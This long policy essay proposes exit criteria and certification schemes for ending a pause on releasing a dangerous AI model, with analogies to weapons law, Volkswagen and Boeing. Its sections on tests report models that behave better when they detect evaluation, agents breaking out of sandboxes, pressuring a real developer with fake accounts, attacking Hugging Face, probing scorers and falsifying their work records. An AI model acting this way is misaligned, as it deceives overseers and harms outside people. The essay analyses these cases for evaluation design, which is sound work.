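| Measure | Share of testers who find a repeatable way to get working code for at least one of ten secret tasks; share of harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Threshold | Below 1% of testers and below 0.1% of harmless requests |
| Statistical confidence | 95% for each |
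| Evidence required | Full logs from at least 300 testers, none successful; a random sample of ordinary traffic; results of all earlier tests |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, filter or conditions of use |

Assessors could measure most of this today. They can run the code on a copy of the control software to see whether it works, and count how many harmless requests the filter blocks. If 300 testers each worked 100 hours, the total would be 30,000 hours, about six times the effort in the 2025 trial. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding 300 suitable people may be harder. AI agents could supply many more hours of testing, but a thousand copies of one agent might all try the same ideas.

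The choice of attacker rests on judgement. One hundred hours is the time a tester needed to find the only universal method against the second design Cunningham and colleagues tested, and a determined criminal could spend far longer. The 1% threshold is also a judgement, about acceptable risk. If 1,000 professional hackers attacked the model with a success rate just under 1%, almost ten would succeed, and any one of them could publish the method. How quickly the developer notices and blocks a new method therefore matters nearly as much as the filter. A stricter version of the criterion could include surprise drills, in which assessors use a working method and time the developer's response.

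### A draft criterion for the security of model weights

A filter is of no use against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without it.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Claim | A criminal group of ten skilled people with $1 million and no state support cannot copy the weights within three months |
| Model and version | Every copy of the weights of water-utility model 1.0, including backups and copies at cloud providers |
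| Conditions of use | Normal operations, including nights and holidays; the attackers start with one ordinary employee's password |
| Measure | Whether hired teams can remove a decoy file that has the same size and protection as the weights; how fast the servers can send data out |
| Threshold | No team removes the decoy; copying the full weights over the network would take at least 14 days |
| Statistical confidence | None claimed |
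| Evidence required | Reports from five independent teams; a list of every copy and of everyone with access; an outside review of the design |
| Expiry | Six months, any major change to the computers or access rules, or any successful break-in |

The network limit is the easiest part to measure. If the weights fill two terabytes and the servers can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying them out takes more than 18 days, which gives the staff time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the list of copies has to be complete. Assessors can check the list against purchase records and search the company's systems for unlisted copies.

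Five failed break-ins are weak statistical evidence. Even if every team had the same chance of success, five failures would be compatible with a chance of about 45%. The draft claims no confidence level because running 300 three-month attacks on a working company isn't feasible. A made-up figure would look more rigorous but mislead people. The case for security depends mainly on experts judging whether the design leaves a way in, and on whether the five teams resemble the thieves the company should expect. If the company is also worried about foreign intelligence services, the claim is too weak, and hired teams can only partly imitate such an attacker.

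### A draft criterion for unintended behaviour

The third draft concerns harm that nobody requested. Suppose customers use the model as an agent that writes and repairs software for hours without supervision.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not take seriously harmful actions that its user did not request |
| Model and version | Water-utility model 1.0, with the instructions and tools customers will have |
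| Conditions of use | Software tasks of up to eight hours, without access to live utility equipment |
| Measure | Share of tasks in which the model does anything on a fixed list, such as deleting backups, using passwords nobody gave it or switching off monitoring |
| Threshold | Below 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Statistical confidence | 95%, for tasks like those in the test |
| Evidence required | Complete logs of every task; the checker's success rate on violations that assessors planted |
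| Expiry | Three months, or any change to the model, its tools or the permitted tasks |

Assessors can count actions on a list, and the rule of three gives a minimum of 30,000 tasks without a violation. They also have to allow for mistakes by the checker, the software or person reading the logs. If the checker catches only 80% of the violations planted to test it, it will probably miss some real ones too, and the minimum rises to 37,500 tasks. Computers can run many tasks at once, so even eight-hour tasks are feasible.

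This criterion requires three judgements. The first is which actions belong on the list, and a model might do something harmful that nobody thought to include. The second is whether the test tasks resemble the customers' work closely enough. The third and hardest is whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, since some models can recognise when they are being tested.

The copies of a model also share weights, so their failures may not be independent. An unusual error message in a popular program could lead thousands of copies to delete backups on the same afternoon. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would then be about right for an average year but far too low for that afternoon. Test results are therefore much weaker evidence here than in the draft for filters, even with 30,000 tasks rather than 300 testers.

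### Safety cases

Developers can use a safety case to address the parts of a criterion that rest on judgement. A safety case, an idea from older safety-critical industries, must give evidence for each step of its argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for deploying the water-utility model as a chatbot would therefore not cover deploying it as a software agent.

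In the simplest kind of safety case, a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks. The developer of the water-utility model can't use it, because the model's ability to write working attacks is the reason for the pause, so its argument has to be about the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical assistant. Its top-level claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold called T. The developer describes the attacker and the route to harm, tests the safeguards and uses the results to estimate the risk. For the water-utility model, an invented calculation in the same spirit could go as follows:

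- 1,000 professional hackers try to misuse the model in a year.
- 1% of them get working attack code, so there are 10 successes.
- One in 20 of those goes on to damage a utility, which makes 0.5 attacks a year.
- Each attack costs $20 million, so the expected harm is $10 million a year.

If T is $5 million, the model stays off the market, even though its filter may have passed the draft criterion. The calculation lets a critic object to a particular number. Someone who thinks that one success in 200 would lead to an attack can show that the expected harm falls to $1 million, and the two sides can then examine the evidence for the one-in-200 estimate. Neither side can calculate the right value of T, which is a judgement about acceptable harm.

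Westover objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently dangerous model. This objection applies most strongly to unintended behaviour, where the developer would have to argue about what the model will do in untested situations. It is weaker for a filter that has to stop a specified kind of attacker, because paid testers can imitate that attacker reasonably well.

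Even for the filter, most of the uncertainty comes from quantities the test doesn't measure. If the number of hackers who try could be between 200 and 5,000, and the share of successes that lead to damage between one in 100 and one in five, the expected harm ranges from $400,000 to $200 million a year. If the developer hired 600 testers instead of 300 and again saw no successes, both figures would halve, but the higher would still be 500 times the lower. The developer would learn more by finding out how many people attack utilities now and how many utilities have repaired their software.

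## When the AI system or its developer can influence the test

An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a jet engine produces the same thrust on a test stand whether or not an inspector is watching. The model's developer can also keep adjusting it until it does well on that particular test.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone writing such code. Its training material includes many descriptions of AI tests, and a model that can infer what a user wants from small clues can also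 detect that a scenario looks artificial.

### A better score from a more suspicious model

Researchers say a model shows evaluation awareness when its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, or when they find signs of the same thing in its internal activity. This doesn't require an intention to deceive. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

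Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off) and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which was five months older. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

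A model that can recognize tests can score better without behaving better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test in 5% of the test scenarios, it will misbehave in about 38% of them. A newer version with the same two rates that suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios will misbehave in only about 3% of them, even though both versions would misbehave 40% of the time in real use.

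Those numbers are invented, and better training may explain much of the real improvement. Some evidence comes from automated audits in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

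Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox with less awareness of being tested, which counts against awareness as the main explanation. A rough calculation also counts against it. If Mythos 5.2 had kept Mythos 5's 39% rate but behaved perfectly in the 43% of scenarios it took for tests, it would still have misbehaved in about 22% of all scenarios. With AISI's figure of 96%, however, the rate would have fallen below 2% without any real improvement. The two percentages come from different tests, and AISI's includes cases where the model merely considered the possibility, so the true figure is probably somewhere between them. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

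An earlier experiment found that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models broke rules less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so some of the drop might disappear in real use. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

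### Mistaking real people for a simulation

Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

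*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

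Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even though a developer might want to discount it because the model "thought it was only a test". That seems right, since a model that mistakes a customer's network for a simulation could do the same damage there.

Anthropic took its incidents seriously. In the system card (a published safety report) for Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Some of the most useful evidence about how models actually behave had come from tests that accidentally reached the real world.

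### Agents that investigate the scoring

In July 2026 OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained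 deliberate falsifications, all of them small.

The developer did not want any of this, so a test can give a false result even if everyone running it is honest. Assessors therefore have to confirm that the records are genuine before they count anything in them. The incident was unusual, however, because impossible tasks give agents a strong reason to cheat and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The named model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounts for only about 5% of the activity, according to a shorter summary of the same investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI also decided which dates the investigators could cover, and there were so many records that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

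### What the developer chooses

Developers usually run many tests and can decide which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level, even if no votes were falsified.

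In the same paper, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could defend such training as teaching the model what users like, but training a misuse filter on attacks that resemble the exit test would be much harder to defend.

Developers can also train on test material by accident, because popular tests are widely available online. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models descriptions of software faults and asked which file contained each one, without showing them the code. The best result was 76% on tasks from a well-known test and 53% on projects outside it. Memory of the test material probably explains some of the gap, though the well-known projects might also be easier.

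Developers sometimes release a different version of a model from the one that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

Safety testing can involve a less serious version of this when, for practical reasons, testers examine an earlier version of the model than the one released. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before release, and another of its reports calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Any later training might have changed the model, though probably not enough to overturn that conclusion. Outside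 testers need time before a release, so some difference between the tested and released models is hard to avoid unless the developer stops changing the model while they work.

Safeguards can also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. That could be true if the new filter wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests, but assessors would have to attack the filter to check whether it is as robust as the old one.

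A developer can publish detailed results and still keep much of its freedom to decide whether a model passes, if it doesn't publish the pass mark. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that specialists who used Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

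### How the pass rule changes the result

The rule for what counts as a pass can matter as much as the required score. If a model has an independent 97% chance of handling a task correctly on each try, it will pass only about 86% of the time when it must get five tries right in a row. Failures may also cluster, for instance in tasks that involve pictures, so a customer who never uploads a picture might see a far lower error rate than the average.

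A rule can also allow several attempts and count a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. The right rule depends on which outcome does harm. When assessors test whether the water-utility model can write a working attack, one success in several attempts should count, because an attacker needs only one. When they test the filter, it should pass only if it stops every attempt. A developer that reported single-try rates for both tests would make the model seem less dangerous and the filter more effective than they are.

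### Older counterparts

Most of these problems resemble the methods that inflated readiness scores in weapons programmes.

| Problem with an AI test | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| The model behaves better because it recognises the test | Choosing an easy test environment |
| The developer trains on similar items | Choosing an easy test environment |
| The developer reports only some of the tests | Leaving a technology off the list |
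| The developer tests one version and releases another | Borrowing credit from an older design |
| Assessors test the filter or the model alone | Scoring the parts and ignoring the system |
| The developer picks a lenient pass rule | Lowering the required level |
| Agents tamper with the scoring or the records | Forging test results |

Forgery played no part in the weapons cases, and an auditor who suspected it would have looked for a person with a motive. With AI agents, the system under test can itself falsify the evidence. The first row also differs from its counterpart, because assessors can choose a demanding environment in good faith and still get an easy test if the model detects that the environment is a test.

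### Countermeasures and their gaps

Withholding the test items is the best protection against training on them. An outside body could write new attacks for each assessment and keep them secret until it had finished. But if the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the items, so the assessors can't safely use them again. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the items' quality. A model can still recognise a secret test, because a new scenario can look as artificial as an old one. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

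Assessors can check that the tested version matches the released one by testing exactly what customers will get, including the filter and settings, and checking a digital fingerprint of the files on release day. This would have exposed the substitution in the Llama 4 case. These checks don't cover later updates, or customers who connect the model to tools the assessors never tried. They also slow repairs, because a developer that fixes a fault during the assessment has to repeat at least some of the tests.

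Repeating each test many times exposes lucky passes and unreliable behaviour, but it can't correct an error that all the trials share. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, and every trial contains such signs, even 30,000 trials won't show how it behaves without them.

Evidence from real use avoids much of that problem, and it helped expose Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A developer can also study what its model does in real work. During a pause on release, though, the only real users are employees and perhaps a small group of trusted customers, who are unlikely to use the model as criminals would. Rare failures may also appear only after release, when they can hurt people.

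Real records are also hard to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring, but it depends partly on one AI model's ability to recognise misbehaviour by another. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

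Inspecting a model's internals can reveal awareness of being tested that never appears in its written reasoning. Researchers can also suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the test to estimate directly how much awareness affects behaviour. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. However, suppressing one part of a model's activity may disturb others, so the second result isn't a clean measurement of real behaviour. The tools can also miss some awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to inspect a model's internals.

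Even imperfect inspection could help an exit criterion reflect the evidence more accurately. Suppose a model completes 30,000 tasks without a violation, enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of the tasks, assessors could exclude those, and the remaining 17,100 would support only a claim of below 1 in 5,700. If they had to exclude 96%, the remaining 1,200 would support only a claim of below 1 in 400. Even these figures might be too favourable, because the tasks that don't look like tests may also be the ones that offer the least temptation to misbehave.

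## Who would certify that the criteria are met

If a model may have recognised most of its tests as tests, somebody has to decide how strongly its clean record counts as evidence of safety. The developer benefits from a generous judgement, so it matters who makes that decision and who pays them.

### Four jobs that people often merge

The certifier is the person who signs a statement that the model or its safeguard meets the criterion. Somebody also has to set the criterion, somebody has to produce the evidence, and somebody has to check it. For the water-utility filter, a regulator might set the limit of 1% of testers, the developer might run the tests, outside specialists might read the logs and repeat some of the attacks, and an official might sign.

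A company that sets the criterion and also signs off on it can relax a limit it fails to meet, and if it checks its own tests, it can overlook the same mistake twice. Anthropic sets the criteria, runs the tests, checks them and signs off for its own halt on general release, although it gives outside evaluators a lot of access. The developer has the model, the logs and most of the people who understand them, so completely separating these jobs isn't realistic. A more realistic aim is for at least one person who gains nothing from a pass to be able to examine the evidence and refuse to sign.

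### The signature in US weapons law

Future Combat Systems passed its gate into full development with most of its technologies immature. Less than three years later, in January 2006, Congress made one official answerable for the readiness of each major weapons programme. Before a programme could pass this gate, known as Milestone B, the official had to certify that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6.

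The law calls the certifying official the milestone decision authority. According to GAO's *B-2 DMS-M Prototyping Waiver*, in 2013 this could be an under secretary of defense, the head of a Defense Department component such as the Air Force, or that component's acquisition chief. The certifier could therefore work for the service that wanted the weapon.

At first, Congress did not require anyone else to check the evidence. In 2009 it added an independent review by the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, and in 2016 it replaced that with an independent technical risk assessment. *Independent Technical Risk Assessments*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to run or approve this assessment. The assessors may be independent of the programme, but the Secretary, who heads the department buying the weapon, still oversees their work.

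The version of the law in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) also allowed exceptions. The official could waive a condition only after determining that the department could not otherwise meet "critical national security objectives". Congress had to receive the reasons in writing within 30 days. The official then had to review the programme at least once a year until it met the condition, and until then the department's budget documents had to state prominently that it had not. The official could not delegate either the certificate or the waiver, so one identifiable person was always responsible for the decision.

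In practice, waivers were common. GAO's 2015 *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* covers 18 programmes that had passed Milestone B since 2009. Ten of them had received a total of 19 waivers. Eight concerned funding, six an early design review, and five the trade-offs between cost, schedule and performance. Officials mostly attributed the funding waivers to the timing of the annual budget, which is a weak reason to invoke national security. One funding waiver remained in place for more than three years.

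None of those 19 waivers concerned technology, but the department did waive the technology condition for a new rescue helicopter in 2014. Officials argued, perhaps correctly, that other weapons already used the same technologies. They relied on a 2006 assessment for an earlier helicopter that the department later cancelled. The condition was meant to make officials check the technology before the programme passed the gate, but the department planned the new assessment for the summer of 2015, after it had passed.

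The Air Force also granted waivers to its own programmes. In 2018 its acquisition chief, Will Roper, let a training aircraft and new navigation satellites skip their design reviews and technical risk assessments, Inside Defense reported. The Air Force had already announced the first contracts, worth up to a combined $16.4 billion.

Congress loosened the law in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the change as replacing requirements with factors, with the aim of "streamlining" approval. The official previously had to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. Under the current U.S. Code, the official confirms having considered a list of factors, including whether such a demonstration has succeeded. On a plain reading, Level 6 is no longer a strict legal minimum, because an official could consider the fact that a technology has never worked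 outside a laboratory and still approve the programme.

The same amendment removed the waiver, because an official who only has to consider a condition doesn't need permission when a programme misses it. It also removed the ban on delegation and the warning in budget documents. Congress still receives a written record of each decision within 15 days and can ask for the reasons. Since more than half of the programmes in GAO's count had needed waivers, the old certificate was probably a weaker assurance than it appeared. But outsiders could at least see from a waiver which condition a programme had missed. The drafters of an AI exit test would face the same choice of wording, and a developer could much more easily show that somebody had considered its filter's failure rate than that the rate was low enough.

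Withdrawing an approval may not stop the work. In July 2024 the US Department of Defense rescinded Milestone B approval for Sentinel, a nuclear missile programme that was projected to exceed its budget by 81%. Rosenberg reports in *LGM-35A Sentinel missile programme EMD certification revoked amid Nunn-McCurdy budget breach* that development was set to continue. Sentinel lost its approval because of cost, not immature technology, but an AI company could likewise keep selling a model after losing its certificate unless the law penalised it for doing so.

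### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. As the project went on, the FAA gave them more of the checking, including work on the flight controls that contained MCAS, the system involved in both crashes.

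A US House committee reported on the crashes in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

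In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the system worked. Even a government certifier is easy to mislead when it learns about a product mainly from the product's maker.

The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. Giving the government final sign-off would therefore not have been enough on its own.

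An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly. In November 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue these certificates for new 737 MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that power, and Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

Yet inspecting individual aircraft more strictly would not have exposed MCAS, because the fault was in the approved design. A December 2020 law addressed the design stage. It requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, and to review the main safety assumptions behind an unusual new feature before delegating work on that feature. Supervisors who interfere with these employees can face fines. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had improved its arrangements, but that managers could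 still retaliate against the employees through pay and layoff decisions.

An AI regulator would have the same reason to delegate, since the people who best understand a new model work for the company that made it. The regulator could reasonably let them run routine tests, but letting them decide which abilities need testing would be riskier, because an omission would be hard for anyone else to notice.

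### The developer and the auditors it hires

A developer has the most access to its own model, usually has the most skill, and can always refuse to release the model, as Anthropic has done more than once. But a developer is not independent, and its executives can reverse a refusal whenever they want.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. By the same date, each is to set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and a committee of independent board members should aim to meet to review compliance.

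Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have nothing fixed to audit against. The companies also write the standards. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without producing an audit result. Still, the auditors may learn how these companies work, which would be useful if audits later became mandatory.

An auditor hired by the company sees only what the contract allows. If the auditor refuses to sign, the company can release the model anyway or look for another auditor. Suppose five firms are available, each with an independent 20% chance of passing a bad filter. A company that can ask all five has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that passes it. The company may not need to ask more than one, because auditors who want repeat business have a reason to give the answer their clients prefer.

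An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. The law there required certain factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In a study published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo found that these auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

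The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model. A regulator could still copy all the changes by charging developers a levy, choosing an evaluator at random and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) sets out its main terms. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to report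 it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model.

The bill would count a risk as catastrophic if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. If an attack on a water utility cost $20 million and hurt nobody, it would take 50 attacks to reach $1 billion. So the government might be unable to block the water-utility model unless it could show that the attacks would poison people or that a judge should add up the damage from separate attacks.

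*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects objections to the bill from AI safety advocates. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model on sale.

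Anthropic's spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the section overriding state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft for its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

One reason to involve a judge is to protect companies from unfair refusals. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter that gave no details of its concern, and a court could have demanded some. But a judge does not protect the public from an evaluator that passes a bad model, because a case reaches the court only if the government brings it.

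The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, which matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose one of 300 testers gets past the water-utility filter. The observed rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. A developer required to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% could not do so. But the government could not show that the rate is above 1% either, so under the draft the model would go on sale.

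### Private or government evaluators

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table compares the proposals with the accord and Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks the model | Who can stop a release |
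|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Only the company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody, apart from the bill's own definition of catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, since it has no binding federal standard | Independent private organisations | The government |
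| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through its licensing system | Independent private organisations | The government, which must approve each release first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

Licensing private evaluators has a clear advantage over letting companies hire whomever they like, because a regulator can revoke the licence of an evaluator that is too lenient. Private organisations can also pay more than the government and hire specialists faster. But evaluators would still have to compete for business if each developer could choose among them. The FRONTIER Act has a further weakness as a test for ending a pause, because its evaluators would have no binding federal standard to apply. This would make it easier for a developer to find a lenient evaluator.

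The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. This suits a pause better than a power to block releases, because a model would not be released by default if the regulator was short of staff or undecided. But slow officials could also hold back a safe model for months.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. They could watch the tests as they happened instead of reading a report afterwards, and ask the engineers about results that looked too good. Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican backer, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

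People who work in a company every day can come to see things as its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how many years they may stay at one site. AI evaluators might also hope for a job at the company they inspect, at several times their government salary. Congress could require a waiting period before they take such a job, but this would make them harder to recruit.

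Hashim and colleagues call timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the delayed measures include the safety standards and the evaluators, the government could start a pause in the first year and have nobody ready to certify that it should end.

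Many advocacy groups prefer a government standard. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", a description that fits the White House accord fairly well.

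### The unpublished US review

The US government already reviews new models, but it has not published the rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It grew out of an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026. Conner writes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

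The government and the press have described the review very differently. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously made that choice themselves. The White House says that taking part is "voluntary", that the government gives advice, and that the companies approve their own releases.

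Both accounts could be partly true. A company can be legally free to ignore the government's advice and still follow it, especially a few weeks after the June order against Anthropic. Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for how the system works, but Hashim and colleagues also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

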